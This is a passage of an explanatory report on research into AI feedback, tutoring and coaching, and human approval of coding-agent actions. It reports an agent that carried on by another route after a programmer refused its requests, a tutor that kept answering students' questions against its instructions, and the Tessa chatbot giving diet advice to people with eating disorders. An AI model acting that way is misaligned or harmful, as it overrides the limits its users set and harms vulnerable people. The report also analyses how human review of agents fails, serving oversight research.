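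Reviewers later revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Thakkar and colleagues picked 100 revised reviews from those that had incorporated more than 60% of their feedback. Two AI researchers compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Because of how the reviews were picked, this result is weak evidence about the typical review. Acceptance rates didn't change significantly.

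Reviewers themselves were less positive about the feedback. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of them, who rated it 4.51 out of 7 for relevance and 3.88 for being constructive. Some complained that it dealt only with wording. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, either because they could see that a comment added nothing or because they were more fixed in their habits.

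The ICLR system left judgement to the reviewer, and a conference can try to require this by rule. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on LLMs and others to a policy that allowed help with understanding papers and polishing text, but not with criticism. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. In an anonymous survey, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. Many were unsure which uses counted as polishing and which as judging.

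### Which safeguards help

A published standard lets writers challenge a comment, but examples seem to guide scoring better than longer instructions do. Rangel and Davalos combined the scores of their three best models with essay length and used human-scored essays to fit the result to the human scale. Agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, reached 0.72 with 25 of these essays and 0.76 with 100. It was less dependable on new essay topics, falling below 0.70 for two of seven. Students could also pad their essays if they learned that length counted.

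Giving comments before a score may encourage writers to read the comments, though none of these experiments tested that. It is less likely to make the score more accurate. Kimi-K2.6 produced about 1,860 tokens (word fragments) per essay, including its reasoning, but agreed with human raters less than Gemma 4 31B, which produced 62.

Questions are safer than rewrites when the author's own view or voice matters. Asking "How late are the reports, and what did it cost the team?" would prompt the manager to add facts about Dana, whereas the polished sentence removed one. The ICLR trial supports this approach for experts, but a beginner may not know the answer to a good question. For opinion pieces, a product could hold back its suggestions until the writer has a draft. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, follows this rule himself, although the experiments didn't test it.

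Blind scoring prevents a marker from reacting to a name or a photo, but it would not have closed the gap that Gayed found, because the model already saw only the topic and the essay. Hiding everything about the writer could even backfire, since *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* suggests that a model without such background may hold everyone to the standard of an idealized native speaker. Developers can check for this by comparing the scores a model gives to the same answer worded in several styles.

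For marks that count, the strongest safeguard is a second human marker who marks the work before seeing the AI's score. Otherwise, automation bias may lead the marker to copy that score. A second AI model is a poor substitute, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two or more points on the same 36 essays. Most of these were long, strong essays that the models underrated. A school that can't mark everything twice could double-mark the work near grade boundaries and a random sample of the rest. Checking only the boundaries would miss an excellent essay that the AI had given a middling mark far from any boundary.

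## AI coaching and tutoring

Coaching is repeated guidance towards a goal. The coach helps someone set the goal, assesses where they stand, gives advice, follows up, and adjusts the plan. In tutoring, the goal is to learn something. A bad comment on an essay affects one draft, but a coach bases each round of advice on the previous one, so an early mistake can persist for months.

### How each step can fail

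Suppose a man with a history of anorexia asks a fitness app to help him lose five kilos by June.

| Step | What the app does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | Accepts five kilos by June | He shouldn't be losing weight |
| Assess | Reads the meals he logs | He logs meals that he skipped |
| Advise | Suggests cutting 500 calories a day | The advice suits many users but is dangerous for him |
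| Follow up | Reminds him to keep up his streak of daily logins | The streak measures his use of the app, not his health |
| Adjust | Lowers his calorie target because he met the last one | The better he follows the plan, the more it harms him |

Coaches often use the SMART framework, under which a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes an LLM coach for university students that followed this framework. A weight goal such as "five kilos by June" could meet all five criteria, because none of them concerns safety. A scale connected to the app would correct a user's false report of their weight, but it would also confirm that they were on track, even if the goal was unsafe.

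How an AI coach follows up with users depends on what its developer counts as success. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026) describes Sweetch, a diabetes-prevention app whose algorithm learns which notifications to send from rewards and penalties based on users' behaviour. If such an algorithm is rewarded when people go for a walk, it will learn to send reminders that get them walking. Rewarding it when they open the app will instead teach it to bring them back to the app, which in a chatbot could encourage emotional dependence.

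A tutor can also fail by doing the student's work. This is hard to notice because the student's scores rise while the help is available.

### Open chatbots and guarded tutors

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The experiment used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, although the paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

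About fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without laptops or notes. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had an open chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. It had instructions to ask for the student's own work first, then give hints, and never reveal the full solution.

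The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the textbook group.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no significant effect on exam scores.

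When the researchers asked the open chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it got only 51% right. But its mistakes probably don't explain the lower exam scores. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, even though students should have found them easier to catch, so Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were simply copying the answers. Students had a reason to copy, because practice scores counted towards their grades.

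Students who used the open chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A company that relied on students' opinions would have missed the harm.

The experiment covered one subject at one school, and students took the exam right after practicing. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026) that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions, so a better tutor might do more than prevent harm.

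### When the answers are always right

A more accurate model doesn't remove the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. GPT-5 had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems.

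In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74%. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants could avoid exclusion with AI's help. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before any help was available. Among the 585 people it included, the gap was smaller but still significant, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

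In the first experiment, people who had used AI were also more likely to skip the final problems (20% versus 11%). In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them perform worse when they work without it.

In the second experiment, the 61% of people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

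But participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints protected them. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the group that never had access. Those 37 may have been better at fractions or more motivated, and three easy problems at the start were probably too few to reveal that difference.

### How programmers used the help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment for Anthropic, studied people learning a new tool for work. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

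The AI group scored about 50% and the others about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could be due to chance. Several people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant, in some cases up to 11 minutes.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, and Anthropic suggests this is how they learned to find them.

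The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
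| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the people. Still, two groups used almost the same approach, having the assistant write the code, but the people who then asked questions about the code scored 86% and the others scored 39%. Time spent with the assistant doesn't explain who learned, since the people who used it to fix errors took the longest and scored the lowest.

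The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the programmers without AI. Using AI this way may therefore have avoided harming their learning without improving it. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

### Tutors that improved learning

The best evidence that AI can improve learning is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to use them immediately or wait a term.

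The researchers compared exam results with those from earlier years, using only exams that students took without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. An analysis of class averages gave a gain of 0.26.

The instructors built practice tools, role-playing exercises and coaches that answered questions with questions. Most of these tools required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. This design is similar to that of the guarded tutor in Turkey, which prevented harm but didn't raise exam scores.

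Several other differences could explain the better result. The university tools used newer models and were part of a course for a whole term rather than four sessions. Instructors could also improve the tools as they saw where students got stuck. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so some of the gain may have come from replacing that harmful habit. The trial was too small to show which designs worked.

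The guards didn't always hold. One instructor rewrote the instructions several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions for the students.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller trial that compared AI with human tutors. Google and the maths platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils who got LearnLM's help did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. But a human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it, and approved 76.4% with at most one or two characters changed. The trial didn't test how pupils would have done if they had received the other 23.6% unedited.

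### The Tessa chatbot

Health coaching advice that is fine for most people can harm a product's intended users. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users weight-loss advice.

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver a fixed programme for preventing eating disorders, without generative AI, the Houston Herald reports. According to Michigan Public (2023), AI features added later produced its weight-loss advice. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who developed the programme, said that the programme didn't include the advice and that she didn't know how it had got into the chatbot.

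*AI is not even close to being ready to replace humans* recounts that Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had struggled with an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa and said it recommended losing one to two pounds a week. According to BBC News' *Eating disorder group pulls chatbot sharing diet advice* (2023), other users posted screenshots in which Tessa reportedly kept recommending dieting after they had told it about an eating disorder. A clinician who tested it said advice to cut calories would support the symptoms of an eating disorder.

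Losing a pound or two a week is ordinary advice for an overweight adult, so reviewers who didn't know the audience might have approved the replies. By these accounts, Tessa failed even when users had given it the most important fact, that they had an eating disorder. A current LLM would probably respond better to someone who mentions an eating disorder, but many people won't mention it. The case also shows why a developer should repeat safety tests after adding a feature, since the original programme's results no longer applied to the version people were using.

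### Trials of health and career coaches

In the strongest trial of an automated health coach, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to the Sweetch app or to a remote programme with human coaches (*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*). After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met targets for weight, exercise or blood sugar.

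The researchers decided beforehand to count the app as no worse if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points. That margin is generous when only about 32% of people succeed, but the results ruled out a shortfall larger than 8.2 points. The trial had no group without coaching, so it doesn't show how much either programme helped.

*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that 63.9% of people completed an automated diabetes prevention programme, compared with 50.3% of those referred to human coaches. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026) reports that health outcomes were no better with the automated programme, and that people were less likely to prefer the app than the human programme.

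In the follow-up study, 151 people in the app group opened the app on a median of 98 days over 11 months, and less often as time went on. Those who used it most were more likely to meet the targets, but they may have been more motivated to begin with, or early success may have kept them using it.

It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Only 29% of those surveyed agreed that the personalized notifications had helped them, while 50% said the digital scale had. In another study in the systematic review, AI-personalized messages did not improve weight or exercise more than fixed messages did.

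Sweetch worked mainly through tracking and notifications, so its results may not apply to LLM coaches. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) tested an LLM career coach running on Claude Sonnet with 517 people. After two weeks, its users reported more progress towards their goals than people with no support (*d* = 0.33, a small to medium effect). But it did not do significantly better than a written questionnaire on much the same topics. Its clearest advantage was that people felt more accountable to someone, but two weeks is too short to tell whether that feeling lasts.

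In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 68% of 632 participants preferred an LLM's coaching messages to those of human experts when the messages matched their readiness to exercise. The comparison did not measure whether the messages led people to exercise more, and in the diabetes trial people did equally well with the programme they liked less.

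### Hints and fading help

Giving hints before answers is the best-supported remedy for the failures of AI tutors, although most of the evidence shows only that it prevents harm. It works only if the student can't easily get the answer elsewhere. In the Turkish experiment, staff kept students off other websites, but a student at home can paste the problem into another chatbot.

Making AI help slightly harder to get may improve learning a little. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available. A tutor could require one attempt before it offers a hint. But if help is too hard to get, students who are really stuck may quit.

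Fading means reducing help as the learner improves. For fractions, a tutor might start with a fully worked example, then leave out the last step, then leave out all the steps and only check the answer. If the student fails, the tutor goes back one stage. None of these trials measured the effect of fading on its own, but fading addresses the problem that students can learn to depend on hints too.

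A tutor should decide when to fade its help based on what the student can do alone. Suppose a student solves nine out of ten problems with hints and three out of ten without them. A tutor that uses only the first score will move on to harder work too soon. The open chatbot in Turkey would have caused the same mistake, because it raised practice scores while students learned less.

### Screening and human help

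An AI health coach can screen for people at risk before accepting a goal. The diabetes trial excluded people who had severe heart conditions or psychiatric barriers to taking part, or who took medication likely to affect their weight. If an app offers the same coaching to anyone who downloads it, the trial is not evidence that the coaching is safe for those people.

Screening misses some people who have a disorder and flags others who don't. Suppose 200 of an app's 10,000 users have an eating disorder, and a short questionnaire identifies 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It will flag 160 people with a disorder and 980 without one, and miss 40. Refusing to serve everyone it flags would turn away mostly people without an eating disorder. A milder response, such as removing calorie targets and offering a conversation with a clinician, would do less harm when the flag is wrong.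 The app would also need to watch for later signs, such as rapid weight loss, because the questionnaire missed 40 people.

Some coaches have instructions to stay "non-clinical", as the one for university students did. This limits the advice they give, but it doesn't help them recognize someone who needs a clinician.

An AI coach can hand a user over to a human only if one is available. NEDA was closing its helpline as it promoted Tessa, removing the people who could have taken over. A developer should decide in advance which signs trigger a handover, who responds, how quickly, and what the coach does in the meantime. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for disadvantaged students that had rules for escalating safety concerns, banned the AI from giving answers and made students reflect on their strategies. The study found that the programme supported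 students' ability to manage their own learning, but it tested all these rules together.

Having a person check every message, as Google and Eedi did, is safer than waiting for a warning sign, but it costs much more. Tutors who approve three out of four messages almost unchanged may also stop reading them closely.

### Measuring progress without the tool

A product's own records, such as how much people use it, are a poor measure of whether its coaching works. In the university trial, exam scores rose while engagement and course ratings did not change significantly. In the diabetes trial, more people finished the automated programme, but their health was no better.

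*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data show people applying skills, but not whether they are developing new ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though only one has learned from it. A short test without AI can distinguish between them, and it is more informative a week or two after the lesson. The tutor can use the result to decide how much help to give next.

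For health coaching, the equivalent is a measurement taken outside the app. In the diabetes trial, staff weighed participants and tested their blood sugar, and wrist monitors recorded their exercise. The warehouse worker's coach had only her log, which showed eight weeks without a missed session. A physiotherapist who checked the strength and feeling in her foot after two weeks could have seen that she needed a doctor.

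## Human approval: fatigue, deference and lost skill

The person who approves a coding agent's command or a diagnosis suggested by hospital software is the safety check on a system that is usually right.

That check depends on whether the person can recognize a bad request and is willing and able to refuse it. The warehouse worker's agent asked for her approval to tell her employer that she was fit for full duties. To refuse, she needed to see the message itself, have time to read it, and know that a numb foot made it untrue. She also needed a reason to refuse that outweighed her wish to finish the paperwork, and the authority to stop the agent from sending the message.

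An agent may continue after a person refuses its requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who turned down several of an agent's requests while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking and carried on in a different way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating a factory or an aircraft leaves the operator to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. But operators who only watch get little practice, so their skills fade. They then have to take over in the unusual situations that demand the most skill. People are also bad at watching closely when almost nothing happens.

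Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening to people who oversee agents. An agent's user is less idle than Bainbridge's operator because the requests keep coming, but most of them take no skill to answer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a hasty "yes" counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write confident proposals that are easy to skim. This is a prediction, but chatbots seem to have learned to flatter people from users' thumbs-up ratings in much the same way.

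### Why people miss rare dangers

Laboratory experiments suggest that people will overlook harmful requests if most requests are harmless. In these experiments, people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

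Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people start to demand more evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. People may also stop searching sooner, but they don't seem to get worse at telling targets from other objects. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as beginners. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention.

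The comparison is imperfect because approving a command differs from searching an image. The effect also often depends on feedback. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people who never learned whether their answers were right did not become more reluctant to report rare targets. An agent's user gets some feedback, but it can be misleading because most approved commands run without visible harm, and some harm, such as a leaked password, may stay hidden.

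People approve harmful requests even when such requests are common, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which half of all requests were unsafe. People who saw only a short description of each action still approved 55% of the unsafe ones.

### What Anthropic measured

The largest test of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

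Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

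Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, five of them dangerous, and its user approves 97% and refuses the other 30. If the user spots dangerous commands as often as the testers did (13.6% of the time), they will catch 0.68 of the five on average. About four dangerous commands will run, and about 29 of the 30 refusals will block something safe.

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is weak evidence of poor review by itself, because a perfect reviewer would refuse only the five dangerous requests in 1,000 and approve 99.5%. The testers' 13.6% is the better evidence, though it still beats chance. Someone who refused 30 of the 1,000 requests at random would stop an average of 0.15 of the five dangerous ones, or 3%.

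The testers also had little at stake, since they were not working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In visual search, motivation reduces the rare-target effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) also found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal. Developers protecting their own work might catch more than 13.6%. The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

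The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with a request when it gives them something to judge. But a user may reject a sound plan just because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans people catch.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells the automated alternative and published the figures when it made that the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) agreed that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely, but pointed out that the automated check would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

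### How developers decide what to approve

Survey evidence also suggests that working developers give many approval requests little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

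Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not clearly more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference could be due to chance. An agent's actions can do harm that never shows up in the code, such as sending a password to a stranger.

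Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. These results give little support to the idea that warnings alone will make people review actions more closely, though awareness probably doesn't cause them to review less.

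Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they paid closer attention to riskier requests, meaning those to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These findings rely on volunteers' own reports, and people may overstate how carefully they read.

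People can also stop requests from appearing. Among 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A developer who has clicked "allow" 20 times may just be tired or rushing to meet a deadline.

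More careful review takes time, and people may not notice when they haven't done enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned participants that these covered only the basics. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

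A visible failure made participants more alert, but the effect may not have lasted. When the hidden fault came in the task right after a failed check, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one success can be enough for people to relax again.

### Doctors and a single suggestion

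Professionals with years of training also defer to wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

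Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to stop them from deferring to its wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group that got unaltered advice. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done without it.

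Fatigue can also make doctors ignore good advice. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit.

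Tired developers click "allow" and tired doctors click "override" for the same reason, which is to clear a prompt and get back to work. This habit leads developers to accept dangerous actions and doctors to reject warnings. But a high approval or override rate doesn't prove carelessness. Many alerts don't apply to the patient, and doctors are right to override those.

### Losing the skill to object

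Someone who approves an AI's work all day may become worse at doing that work alone, and so worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. It compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

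The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The study also can't show whether the loss was permanent or would occur with other kinds of AI.

The programming experiment suggests why such a loss would matter for approval. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Catching an agent's mistakes seems to depend on knowing the underlying work, which people practise less when an agent does it for them. Beginners may never learn it, a risk that Anthropic's experiment with a new code library also suggested.

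### Who takes the blame

If approval is unreliable, requiring it could make things worse. Ben Green made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found that they expected people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies also give flawed systems legitimacy, because an agency can defend software it shouldn't be using by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

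Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the company that built the system, even if the operator had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent asking a developer for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. If that code deletes a client's records, the log will show that the developer approved the request.

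Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures come from doing it badly. Review may work much better when requests are rare and informative and the person has time to consider them. The rejection rate for plans gives some support to this, and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved far fewer unsafe actions when they had more information.

Green's proposal is compatible with that reply. The proposal would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, before using the system. A company could test an approval screen in the same way, by measuring what share of harmful requests people catch. If they catch 14%, the company shouldn't count the screen as its main safeguard.

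### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
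- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

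These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates that law to July 2026. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products as a safety component from 2 August 2028. A coding agent's permission requests would usually fall outside these rules.

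Article 14 covers most of what a reviewer needs, including the power to reject the system's output, but it is less clear about time and workload. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who write such rules rarely consider whether a reviewer can realistically meet these demands at every decision. The requirement to support awareness of automation bias may also achieve little on its own, since the AI-trained doctors and the developers who knew about security problems still approved things they shouldn't have or hadn't checked.

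### Asking less often

The most direct remedy for fatigue is to send the reviewer fewer requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and a filter sends the reviewer only 20, including four of the dangerous ones. The filter allows the rest, so the fifth dangerous request runs without review. A fresh reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous requests they see would stop 0.68 on average. A tired reviewer who sees all 1,000 requests and catches 5% of the dangerous ones would stop only 0.25. With the filter, dangerous requests would also make up 20% of what the reviewer sees instead of 0.5%, which should weaken the rare-target effect.

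*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which requests about routine actions use up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones. The model has not been checked against real reviewers. It also depends on a filter that can recognize risky actions, but reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which ones were risky (a kappa of 0.52).

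One experiment suggests that cutting the number of approval requests is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some people approved actions one at a time. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

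The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who were asked about every action. Of the 140 rules people set, 114 were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. People then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead were allowed automatically by an "allow" rule.

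Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later put all new recruits in the rules group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The session was also too short to show much fatigue. Still, the result suggests that people may not use the attention they save to examine the remaining requests more closely.

Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans are among the most informative things agents show people, while most approval requests in current products show only a raw command. A plan can help the user notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. But the agent may later do something the plan didn't mention, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Plan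 review therefore works best if the agent has to ask again before departing from the plan.

Designers can also narrow what "Always Allow" permits. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limited each such permission to a specific boundary, while the ordinary version gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. For example, a developer could let an agent edit files in one folder but not elsewhere on the computer. This limits the damage from a careless approval, though it doesn't make people read more carefully.

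### Showing the effect

An approval request can look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their instruction.

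Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
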